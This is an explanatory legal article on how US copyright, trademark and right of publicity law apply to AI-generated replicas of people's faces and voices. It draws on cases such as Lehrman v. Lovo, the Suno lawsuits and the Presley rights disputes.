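# Copyright, trademark and the right of publicity: which US law protects a person's face and voice in AI-generated media

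## Three laws and the parts of a performance

In the United States, no single law governs the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate a person's face or voice. People who object to an imitation usually rely on one or more of three bodies of law. Copyright protects original works recorded in a lasting form, such as films, photographs and sound recordings. Trademark law protects the words, images and sounds that buyers use to identify the source of a product. The right of publicity, which exists only under state law, gives people control over certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name, voice and likeness (recognisable appearance).

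The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such an imitation a "digital replica", which it defines as a video, image or audio recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual". The definition covers both authorised and unauthorised replicas, whether or not they are made with AI. The musician Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used AI to release his first song in over a decade. "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI-generated vocals in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, drew more than fifteen million views on social media, and neither artist knew about it before its release. Both songs use a voice clone, a digital replica of a voice that can say or sing words the person never did. Some of the most important older cases concern sound-alikes, who are humans imitating someone else's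 voice.

### One broadcast, several owners

Elvis Presley sang songs including "Hound Dog" in his first appearance on the American television variety programme *The Ed Sullivan Show*, on 9 September 1956. A clip of that performance contains several things that different people can own.

The song, meaning the words and music apart from any singer, is one copyrighted work. Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller wrote "Hound Dog", and Big Mama Thornton recorded it in 1953, before Presley did, as Schwimmer Legal's *Finally an Elvis Reference* (2003) points out. A song's writers hold the copyright at first and often transfer it to a music publisher. Thornton's and Presley's recordings each have a separate copyright, and a record company usually holds the copyright in a recording. The Copyright Act's definition of a sound recording excludes sounds that accompany a film or television programme, so the soundtrack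 of the Sullivan broadcast is treated as part of the footage.

Federal copyright did not cover recordings made before 15 February 1972, including many of Presley's, until Congress extended it to them in the Music Modernization Act of 2018. According to the University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings*, their owners had previously relied on court-made law in some states, which was expensive to enforce and uncertain in its results.

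Footage normally belongs to the studio or producer, or to whoever has bought the rights since. Several owners of Presley material sued together over *The Definitive Elvis*, a 16-hour video biography that used their material without licences. According to the 2003 appeal opinion in that case, *Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Passport Video*, reprinted in Lumen Learning's *Fair Use in Copyright*, SOFA Entertainment owned several of Presley's appearances on *The Ed Sullivan Show* and charged $10,000 a minute for their use. The Promenade Trust owned two later television specials, the 1968 comeback and *Aloha from Hawaii*.

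The judges in that case accepted that widespread copying of the television clips would undermine the market for licensing them, but thought this unlikely for the still photographs and the music. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Elvis Presley Enters., Inc. v. Passport Video*, also records this difference. World Screen's *Passport International Productions Loses Elvis Copyright Suit* reported that a trial court eventually awarded $2.8 million in damages and legal fees to SOFA, Leiber and Stoller, and Elvis Presley Enterprises, which manages the estate's assets and owned home movies used in the set.

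A still photograph of the performance is also a separate work. Its copyright usually belongs to the photographer, or to the photographer's employer if taking the picture was part of the job.

Copyright does not cover the remaining parts of a performance, which are the performer's name, face and voice. It protects a particular photograph, video or recording, "but not a face, voice, or performance style in the abstract" (Cravens and Stott, 2026, *Who Owns an AI Celebrity*). The right of publicity covers the name, face and voice most directly. It belongs to the performer and, in states that recognise a postmortem right, passes at death to heirs or buyers. Trademark law can cover a name that works as a brand. It can also cover false endorsement, which is the use of someone's identity in a way that misleads buyers about whether that person approved.

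Trademark law and the right of publicity often both protect a name. Elvis Presley Enterprises made claims under both when it sued over a bar called The Velvet Elvis, according to Judge King's appeal opinion. The company lost at trial but won its trademark claim on appeal.

An advertiser who licensed the "Hound Dog" clip from SOFA would have permission to copy the footage. The advertiser would still need a licence for the song, and would normally need the estate's consent to use Presley to sell a product.

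In November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and the holders of his music rights sued Suno, an AI music generator. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reported that the plaintiffs allege both copyright infringement and a violation of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a state statute against unauthorised use of performers' voices and likenesses, including AI imitations. They filed nearly 50 recorded examples and want the court to order the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs and that it works with outside companies to screen users' uploads. The allegations remain unproven.

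### Federal and state law

The Copyright Act and the Lanham Act, the main trademark statute, are federal laws that apply in every state. The right of publicity comes from state statutes and state common law, which judges develop case by case. Most states recognise the right in some form, but the U.S. Copyright Office found that its scope varies considerably between states. Indiana's statute covers gestures and mannerisms, for instance, while some other states protect only certain groups, such as soldiers or the dead. The same voice clone may therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

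Federal courts can also hear state-law claims. The Presley plaintiffs brought their Tennessee claim in a federal court in California, together with their federal copyright claims. The division between state and federal law also matters because of preemption, by which federal law displaces a state-law claim that covers the same ground. A defendant who persuades a judge that a publicity claim is really a copyright claim may defeat it without arguing about whose voice is on the recording.

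### How a generator makes something new

A voice generator is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first convert recordings into numerical form, often a grid that gives the strength of the sound at each pitch and moment. In a common training method, the network produces sound for a given text, and a program measures how far that sound differs from the real recording, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions with many speakers, the network can produce plausible speech in general. To clone one person's voice, developers either continue training on that person's recordings or use another network to reduce a short sample to a list of numbers that describe the voice's distinctive features, such as timbre, cadence and breathiness. Developers train many image and video generators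 in a related way, by adding random noise to pictures and training a network to remove it. With enough pictures of one person, the network can reproduce that person's face.

When a user types a new sentence, the network combines the text with what it has learned about the voice and calculates new audio. An image generator of the kind just described starts from random noise and gradually removes it to form a picture that fits the request. Neither process normally plays back an old clip, so the result may share no audio or film frames with anything the person recorded. There are exceptions, because networks sometimes memorise parts of their training material. Record companies suing Suno and Udio allege that both can produce music closely resembling well-known songs. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* describes one test in which the record companies combined a prompt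 for 1950s rock and roll with lyrics associated with Chuck Berry.

Copyright law distinguishes between copying a recording and generating a new one. Under Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the rights of a sound recording's copyright owner do not extend to a recording made entirely of independently produced sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the protected ones. Congress adopted the rule in 1971, when imitations were made by sound-alike performers in a studio.

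In 2025 a federal judge in New York applied it to voice clones in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* The plaintiffs, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sold recordings through a freelance website for $1,200 and $400. They alleged that the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration, and had promised to use the recordings only internally, Lehrman's for research and Sage's as test scripts. Lovo then allegedly offered subscribers clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

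The judge assessed the copyright claims separately, according to how the recordings had been used. Lovo had allegedly played part of Sage's original recording in a presentation to investors, and that claim went forward because this is ordinary copying. The claim over training failed because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training is or how it works, though the judge allowed them to try again. The claim over new speech in the cloned voices also failed, because such speech fell under section 114(b). The actors could pursue claims to their voices themselves under New York's Civil Rights Law, the state's version of the right of publicity, along with claims for breach of contract and under state consumer protection law.

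### What it means to survive a motion to dismiss

"Went forward" here means only that the claims survived Lovo's motion to dismiss, a request that the judge throw out a lawsuit before either side has to prove anything. Most rulings on AI imitations so far come from this stage. The judge presumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether those facts amount to a claim that is "plausible on its face". The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). It added in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a complaint must contain facts from which a judge could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable, not just recite the elements of a claim.

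A claim that survives a motion to dismiss moves on to evidence gathering, and it may still fail before or at trial. The judge in *Lehrman* accepted for the time being that colleagues who heard the clone on a podcast took it for Paul Lehrman's voice. He did not find that the clone, Kyle Snow, sounds like Lehrman, and Lovo can still dispute the colleagues' account. Cravens and Stott make the same point about *Young v. NeoCortext* (2023), in which a California court let a publicity claim proceed against the maker of a face-swapping app without holding that every face swap is unlawful.

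Dismissals also differ in how useful they are to other judges. In *Lehrman*, the court dismissed the training claim for lack of detail, which a better complaint might fix. It dismissed the claim over the clones' output because of what a statute means, and more detail would help only if the actors could allege that Lovo's software reproduces their actual recordings. The second kind of ruling is more useful to other judges because, although a trial court's decision does not bind them, they can adopt its reasoning. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) describes a court that adopted another trial court's reasoning when it let a claim proceed over Suno's alleged bypassing of YouTube's technical protections to obtain recordings.

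*Passport Video* was further along than any of these cases when it reached the appeals court. The trial judge had already reviewed evidence and found that the copyright owners would probably win, a stronger finding than that their claim was plausible. The appeals judges still said they might have considered the case closer than he did.

### The three laws compared

The table gives the general rules. Older works, including those from the 1950s, have different copyright terms, and the details of the right of publicity vary by state.

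| | Copyright | Trademark | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Fixed works | Source identifiers; also bars false endorsement | Name, likeness, voice and, in some states, other marks of identity |
| Presley example | The song, the records, the footage, the photographs | His name as a brand; his identity where a use falsely suggests approval | His name, face and voice |
| Source of law | Federal: Copyright Act | Mainly federal: Lanham Act | State statutes and common law |
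| What a plaintiff must prove | Ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of original parts of the work | Rights in a source identifier, or an identity buyers recognise, and likely confusion about source, approval or affiliation | Varies. In New York, for a living person: use of name, picture or voice, in the state, for advertising or trade, without written consent |
| How long it lasts | For new works, the author's life plus 70 years; for works made for hire, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first | As long as the mark stays in use and still identifies a source | Generally the person's lifetime, plus any postmortem term |
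| Whether it outlives the person | Yes, until the term ends | Yes, if a successor keeps the mark in use | Only in some states, from 20 years in Virginia to indefinitely in Tennessee if use continues |

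## Copyright: the recording is protected, the face and voice are not

Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Most recordings easily meet both conditions. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that originality requires only independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity, which an alphabetical telephone directory lacked. Under section 101, a work is fixed once someone records it "by or under the authority of the author" in a form stable enough for people to perceive or copy it for more than a passing moment. A live broadcast counts as fixed if the broadcaster records it while transmitting it.

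The format of a recording does not affect whether copyright protects it. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that piano rolls were not copies of the sheet music they played, because people could not read them. *Copyright Law Revision* (1976), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that became the current Act, rejected such distinctions. A work can be recorded in words, numbers, notes, sounds or pictures, even if people need a machine to make sense of them.

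A file of numbers that describes a singer's timbre is therefore fixed in the ordinary sense, but it does not qualify for copyright because nobody wrote or composed the timbre. It comes from the singer's body and habits, and the singer carries it from one song to the next. Section 102(b) also denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even where an original work embodies it, and judges have treated voices as unprotected too. In a 2020 case about the rapper 50 Cent, a federal appeals court distinguished the recognisable sound of his voice, which copyright does not cover, from the recording that contains it.

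Copyright treats faces the same way. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld photographer Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde that a lithography company had copied. The Court based its decision on Sarony's creative choices, including the pose, costume, draperies and lighting. Wilde had no copyright in the portrait, even though it showed his face. Another photographer could have taken a different portrait of him without infringing Sarony's copyright.

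### Why performers seldom own the footage

The producer usually owns an actor's recorded performance, because of the rule about works made for hire. The law treats an employer as the author of anything an employee creates as part of the job. It does the same for whoever commissions certain works, including contributions to a film, if both sides sign a written agreement that the work is made for hire. Film contracts routinely include this agreement, so the studio is the author from the start and the actor has no copyright to assert later.

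*Garcia v. Google* (2015) shows how little copyright protects even an actor who disputes that arrangement. Cindy Lee Garcia was paid $500 for a small part in what she understood to be an adventure film called *Desert Warrior*. The writer and director, Mark Basseley Youssef, instead used about five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video, and dubbed over her lines with an insult to the Prophet Muhammad. After the video spread on YouTube, Garcia received death threats. She asked the courts to make Google remove it, arguing that she owned a copyright in her performance.

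In 2014 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with Garcia by two votes to one and ordered the video taken down. A larger panel reversed that decision the following year, for two main reasons. First, a film is a single work, and if each performer held a separate copyright in a few seconds of it, a production such as *The Lord of the Rings*, with its 20,000 extras, would need permission from thousands of owners. Second, Garcia had not "fixed" her performance, which in copyright law means recording it in a lasting form. Youssef and his crew had recorded it, and she said she had never authorised the film they made. The judges accepted that she had suffered badly, but thought privacy law was a better fit for that kind of harm.

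The decision matters for digital replicas because Garcia's complaint was close to complaints about deepfakes. Someone had made her appear to say words she never said. Copyright did not help her, even though the footage was real.

Federal law does give musicians one narrow right of their own. Under 17 U.S.C. 1101, which Congress passed in 1994, nobody may record a live musical performance without the performers' consent, or copy, sell or broadcast a recording made that way. Performers can obtain the same remedies as copyright owners. As worded, the section would apply to an AI developer who copied a bootleg concert tape into a training set. It does not cover spoken or acted performances, recordings that the musicians agreed to, or imitations.

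### Section 114(b), step by step

A record company's copyright in a sound recording covers less than a novelist's or a film studio's copyright, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act narrows two of the Act's general rights for sound recordings.

The first is the right to make copies. For a sound recording, it extends only to copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording". Duplicating the file infringes, and so does playing a record and recording it with a microphone. In a case against the website MP3.com, a New York court held in 2000 that converting a CD to MP3 is also copying, even though the two files differ slightly.

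The second is the right to make derivative works, which are new works based on an old one. The owner controls only versions in which the actual sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality." This stops pirates from escaping liability by disguising their copies. In *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions* (1974), a federal judge rejected such an attempt under an earlier statute with nearly identical language, finding that re-recordings with barely audible changes still infringed.

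Neither right extends to a recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", however closely those sounds imitate the original. A producer may hire a sound-alike to re-create Elvis Presley's "Hound Dog" note for note, and the record company that owns his version cannot object. The producer still needs a licence for the song, because section 114(b) limits only rights in recordings. If the sound-alike instead reads a weather forecast in Presley's voice, the producer needs no song licence because no song is used.

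Courts are split on whether the word "entirely" prohibits all sampling, the reuse of a fragment of an existing recording. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read it to mean that any sampling infringes, however brief. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a case about a horn sound lasting less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's "Vogue". Both courts accepted that imitation without sampling is lawful, and the Ninth Circuit added that this holds "even if the mimicking is very well done".

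Section 114(b) does not limit the rights in a film's soundtrack, because the soundtrack counts as part of the film. A studio can therefore rely on the broader rights that come with a film, which give it more control over dialogue, music and footage. They give it no control over an actor's voice, because the voice itself is not part of the protected work. The first federal law on sound recordings already excluded soundtracks from its definition of a sound recording, and the exclusion appears in the U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. No. 92-72* (1971).

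### *Lehrman v. Lovo*: the facts

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the New York voice actors who sued Lovo, had established careers. Lehrman had worked on television series including *Blue Bloods*, and Sage on advertisements for major brands and a Marvel video game. The following account comes from their complaint, as recorded in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*

On 29 October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the complaint identifies as Lovo co-founder Tom Lee, contacted Sage through the freelance website Fiverr. When she asked how he would use the recordings, he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, that nobody outside would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, approached Lehrman about recordings for research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would serve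 no other purpose, and asked whether the client might rearrange them. He delivered the recordings only after receiving assurances on both points.

Three years later, the actors heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid subscription to Lovo. Lovo's software, Genny, turns subscribers' text into speech. One of the company's founders had said that customers could make a cloned voice say anything they wanted.

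The actors then looked through Lovo's marketing and found Lehrman's clone, "Kyle Snow", in advertisements and tutorials. They concluded from videos that it was the software's default voice. Sage found her clone, "Sally Coleman", and a video of a 2020 investor event at which Lovo had played her real recording next to the clone so the audience could compare them.

The actors' lawyer demanded in August 2023 that Lovo stop. Lovo answered that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible, and that it had removed them anyway. According to the actors, both voices remained available. They sued in May 2024 and added copyright claims that September, after registering their recordings with the Copyright Office.

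### The copyright rulings

Judge J. Paul Oetken first considered whether the actors still owned the copyrights in their recordings. Fiverr's terms describe delivered work as work for hire and, if that fails, transfer the copyright to the buyer. Under those terms alone, Lovo would own the recordings. But the next paragraph gives buyers of voice-overs only basic rights and requires them to pay extra to use a recording in advertising or to promote a product. Lovo admitted that it had not paid extra. The judge found it plausible that the actors had kept their copyrights and granted a limited licence, which the promises in the chat messages might limit further. Freelancers who sell through a site with different terms could lose on the question of ownership.

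The claim over Sage's real clip was then the easiest to decide, because Lovo had played her actual sounds to investors and the basic licence did not cover promotion. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet thinks Lovo might still have had a good defence later on. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, she points out that defendants generally win when they copy a competitor's work for comparative advertising, and asks how else a company could prove that its clone is as good as a human.

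The judge dismissed the training claim because the actors had not explained training, so he could not tell which of their exclusive rights Lovo might have infringed. He thought they might easily supply that explanation from general information about AI. Tushnet saw a different difficulty in the claim, that of showing that training fell outside the licence. Lovo had told Lehrman that it wanted his recordings for research, and a defendant could argue that building a voice model is research. Lehrman would answer that Lovo had also promised to keep that research internal and academic.

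In their claims over the cloned output, the actors listed the vocal qualities that Genny had captured, including pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness, but did not allege that it could reproduce their original recordings. The judge concluded that they were in effect seeking copyright in their voices, which does not exist, and that section 114(b) permits imitation by software as well as by impersonators. The claim that Lovo had contributed to infringement by its subscribers also failed because the subscribers had made only new speech. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* notes that the judge did not let the actors amend the output claims.

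This reading fits the statute well, but the two kinds of imitation differ. A human impersonator listens to a record and produces the sounds independently, whereas Genny's imitation depended on files that Lovo had allegedly processed to build it. One could argue that output made this way "indirectly" recaptures the recorded sounds, but the statute refers to *actual* sounds, and a generated sentence that Lehrman never spoke contains none of his. The processing of the files is better treated as a question about training.

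The actors filed a new complaint with a fuller account of training. In September 2025, Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The actors' response, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), describes how Lovo allegedly used their recordings and how its product affects the market for them. Judge Oetken scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026 but halted the case on 28 May, after Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company is wound up. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled on whether the new training claim was sufficient.

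### Where copyright does reach synthetic media

Training remains the most promising target for a copyright owner because it normally involves copying. A developer obtains recordings, stores them, and converts them into the numerical form the network uses. Each step can produce a copy, and section 114(b) does not exempt these copies because they reproduce the actual sounds. This is true even if the finished model never produces anything similar. The same reasoning applies to films and photographs. In April 2026, a California judge let most of Getty Images' copyright claims against the image-generator company Stability AI go ahead, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

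Only the copyright owner can bring such a claim, however. If someone trained a video generator on SOFA Entertainment's Ed Sullivan footage, SOFA could object, but a performer who had signed the rights away could not, even if the purpose was to copy that performer's face. Owners may also sell permission. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed its music to the company, and in August 2026 BMG agreed to a licence that lets its artists and songwriters choose whether to take part, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* reports.

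Output can also infringe if it reproduces protected material. A generated track may contain a sampled sound, or a melody and lyrics from someone else's song. A generated video may repeat frames from a film. The question in *Justice v. Suno* was how much a plaintiff must know about such output before suing.

Country singer Tony Justice, his record label and his publishing company sued Suno in June 2025. They allege that Suno copied their songs from YouTube to train its model and that the model produces music substantially similar to theirs. They did not identify any Suno track that resembles a Justice song. They offered about 100 examples that resemble other people's songs, and remarks by Suno's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real artists' vocals and songs. Suno argued that this was not enough.

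Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, disagreed. He wrote that a plaintiff must allege facts that make similar output plausible but need not attach the output. If Suno's model reproduces many songs from its training material, he could reasonably infer that it has reproduced these plaintiffs' songs too. He relied partly on *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists had survived a similar motion with evidence about what an image generator could do. Whether Justice can produce an infringing track will be addressed at the evidence stage. The claim over copying for training also goes ahead, because Suno had not asked the judge to dismiss it.

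The result can be reconciled with *Lehrman* because the two sets of plaintiffs made different allegations. Lehrman and Sage complained of new sentences in their voices, whereas Justice complains of output that repeats his songs, "in part or in whole", and his side owns compositions as well as recordings. Suno (2025) argued in its attack on the original complaint that a new recording infringes an older one only if it borrows the actual sounds. That reading of section 114(b) is well founded, but it would not defeat a claim that Suno had copied a melody. Judge Saylor did not discuss the section in his order, so Suno can presumably raise it again if the plaintiffs produce a track that imitates a recording without sampling it.

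Justice's claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protections rests on section 1201 of the Act, which bars people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Judge Saylor let the claim proceed two days after accepting the same theory in the major record companies' suit. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that a New York judge had let Sony bring a similar claim against Udio in April 2026. None of the three rulings decided how YouTube's protections work or whether anyone unlawfully evaded them.

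Photographs raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because many video generators can animate a single picture of a person. Uploading the picture makes a copy, and the finished video may keep the photographer's lighting, framing and composition. The Supreme Court considered an older version of this problem in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and after Prince died the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The Court held that the first part of the fair use test did not favour the foundation, because the licence's purpose was too close to that of Goldsmith's photograph. Goldsmith was defending her own copyright in the photograph, and Prince's estate had no copyright claim in it. If a generator took only the shape of a face and placed it in a new scene,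 the output might contain nothing of the photographer's, although the upload would still be a copy.

Copyright can also protect a fictional character that an actor played. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit held that a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive to qualify for protection. Disney and Universal rely on such rights in their 2025 suit against the image generator Midjourney, which they accuse of producing pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. The studio usually owns these rights and can object to a generated video of its character even if the character has a stranger's face, but it cannot use copyright to stop a generated video of the actor out of character.

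### Fair use and training

Fair use permits some unlicensed copying, so a developer who has copied protected works may have a defence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. How fair use applies to AI training is unsettled.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* stresses how much the judges' reasoning differed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that the training was fair use but the company's use of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat piracy as decisive. He was more receptive than Alsup to the argument that AI output could flood the market and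 reduce sales of human work, which *Training on Trial* (2026) calls "market dilution". However, the plaintiffs had not presented the evidence to win on that theory.

That theory could matter a good deal to voice actors, whose main fear is that clones will take their work. But section 114(b) lets anyone compete with a recording by imitating it, so a judge might hesitate to count that competition as harm to the copyright. The existing fair use rulings do not resolve this question because they all concern text.

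On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. It held that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing product. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges found 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, original enough to protect, and rejected the fair use defence. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for an association of copyright owners, argues that the reasoning also threatens generative AI companies. But the judges stressed that Ross's was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania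 and the U.S. Virgin Islands, but not those in Massachusetts, New York and California, where music companies and artists are suing Suno and Udio.

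## Trademark: when a person's identity works as a sign of source

Trademark law protects a sign because buyers use it to tell who is selling a product or service. The Lanham Act defines a mark as "any word, name, symbol, or device" that a business uses to identify its goods or services and distinguish them from other people's. Sounds and scents can also be marks, such as the three-note NBC chimes and the smell of Play-Doh (JD Supra). A mark doesn't have to be creative. Gerhardt and Lee (2024) note that the Copyright Office sometimes refuses to register very short sounds because they aren't original enough, while trademark law sets no minimum length. The law firm Knobbe Martens gives the example of Netflix's three-second "tu-dum", which is a registered mark.

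Under the same definition, a voice or face is not a trademark merely because people recognise it. Cravens and Stott observe that people might hear a synthetic voice and think "Taylor Swift" without taking the voice as a sign of who supplies a particular service.

Performers can sue for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which requires no registration. They can also register a name, a clip or an image as a trademark with the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and then object to confusingly similar uses.

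### Suing for false endorsement

Section 43(a)(1)(A) applies to anyone who uses a name, symbol or device in commerce, in connection with goods or services, in a way likely to confuse people about affiliation, origin, sponsorship or approval. A plaintiff usually must prove a distinctive mark and a likelihood of confusion. When the plaintiff is a performer, the performer's identity takes the place of the mark, and the confusion is about whether the performer approved. Under the opinion in *Paul Lehrman, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Lovo, Inc., Defendant*, reprinted by FindLaw, a plaintiff need not be a celebrity or prove that the defendant meant to deceive. However, a completely unknown face could not support a claim, because nobody would think a stranger was endorsing the product.

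Judges assess confusion with a list of factors. Those in New York use eight from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961):

- the strength of the plaintiff's mark
- how similar the two marks are
- how close the two products are in the market
- whether the plaintiff is likely to enter the defendant's market
- evidence that buyers have actually been confused
- whether the defendant acted in good faith
- the quality of the defendant's product
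- how careful and knowledgeable the buyers are

The Ninth Circuit has adapted a similar list for celebrities. It measures the strength of the mark by how well the product's intended customers recognize the plaintiff, and considers how closely the plaintiff's fame relates to the product. No single factor decides a case. In *Electra v. 59 Murray* (2021) and *Souza v. Exotic Island* (2023), models sued over the use of their pictures to promote strip clubs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that celebrities can bring such claims but ruled against the models because they had not shown that confusion was likely.

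A stronger case was *Allen v. National Video* (1985). A video rental chain ran an advertisement showing Phil Boroff, a professional Woody Allen look-alike, posing at a shop counter with the chain's membership card and cassettes of Allen's films. The advertisement contained no photograph of Allen and did not name him as its star. Judge Constance Baker Motley ruled for Allen without a trial. People who rented films knew Allen well, Boroff closely resembled him, and the chain's business was close to his own, so customers might well have thought that Allen had appeared in the advertisement or approved it.

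The decision applies readily to digital replicas in advertising because Allen did not need to show that the chain had copied anything. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for a sound-alike in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*. Claims over real photographs also continue. In May 2026, the singer Dua Lipa sued Samsung for at least $15 million, alleging that it put her picture on television boxes and benefited from an apparent endorsement, according to a Reuters report quoted by Currier (2026).

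### A likeness as the contents of a product

The outcome can change when the likeness is part of what the buyer is paying for. In *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), a publisher put three photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. Ruth's daughters, who had registered his name as a trademark for paper goods such as playing cards and writing paper, sued over the name and, under section 43(a), over his likeness.

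The Second Circuit rejected both claims. Registering the words "Babe Ruth" did not give the family rights in every picture of him. The judges accepted that a particular picture might come to identify a business, but the publisher had used these pictures to show a great baseball player. Despite Ruth's enormous fame, the pictures showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made or approved it.

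In *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), a New Jersey case about a stage tribute to Elvis Presley, the judge found that an image of Presley in a characteristic jumpsuit, holding a microphone in a singing pose, was likely to qualify as a mark. The image had appeared in advertising and promotion for long enough that the public associated it with a particular source of entertainment. The judge refused to treat Presley's likeness in general as a mark.

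In *ETW v. Jireh* (2003), the Sixth Circuit held by two votes to one that a person's likeness does not generally function as a trademark. The case concerned *The Masters of Augusta*, a painting by the sports artist Rick Rush that celebrated Tiger Woods's victory at the 1997 Masters and showed him in three poses. Rush's publisher sold prints of it. ETW, Woods's licensing company, owned a registration for the words "Tiger Woods" that covered art prints, and it claimed practically every image of him as a trademark too. The name also appeared in the material sold with the prints, but there it only described the subject.

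These decisions are compatible with *Allen*. The look-alike falsely suggested that Allen endorsed a chain of shops, while the calendar and the painting each used a famous man as their subject. An advertisement in which an actor's digital replica recommends insurance resembles the one in *Allen*. A film in which the replica plays a part is closer to the painting, although the film's publicity could still mislead people about whether the actor approved.

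### The reasoning in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors whose copyright claims mostly failed, also sued Lovo for false endorsement. Judge Oetken dismissed that claim but rejected Lovo's broadest argument, that the Lanham Act cannot protect a voice at all.

He began with earlier decisions that treated a celebrity's image, likeness or persona as something like a mark. He saw no reason to exclude voices, and noted that in *Facenda v. NFL Films* the Third Circuit read the statutory words "name, symbol, or device" to include them. He also rejected Lovo's argument that the plaintiffs were not famous enough. They had described themselves as sought-after actors with recognisable voices, and he found that adequate at this stage.

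Next, he held that a voice receives protection only when it functions as a mark. He thought celebrity endorsement cases fit this rule awkwardly, because a celebrity's identity is both the sign and the thing being sold. He treated them as a kind of exception, justified partly by people's interest in their autonomy and dignity.

The judge then decided that Lehrman and Sage fell outside the exception. Their clients paid them to read scripts aloud and chose them at least partly for tone, timbre and delivery. One of the actors' own witnesses had said that unauthorised use "waters down the actor's product". In the judge's view, a voice sold this way is mainly a service, but the actors had to show that theirs worked primarily as a sign of source.

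The judge compared the actors' position with that of a company claiming trademark rights in the design of its product. Buyers generally assume that a design is meant to make the product more useful or attractive, even if it is as unusual as a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin. The company must therefore prove secondary meaning, which is evidence that buyers have come to associate the design with a single source. Advertising spending, consumer surveys, media coverage and long exclusive use can help prove it. The actors had alleged little more than that their voices were recognisable and that large companies had hired them. The claim failed for lack of a protectable mark, so the judge did not consider whether anyone was likely to be confused.

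He also worried about the consequences of ruling the other way. A newcomer whose natural voice happened to resemble Lehrman's might face a lawsuit, since intent is not an element of the claim. Owners can also sell trademark rights. The judge cited a case in which the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society, which then used them against his granddaughter when she traded on his name and likeness.

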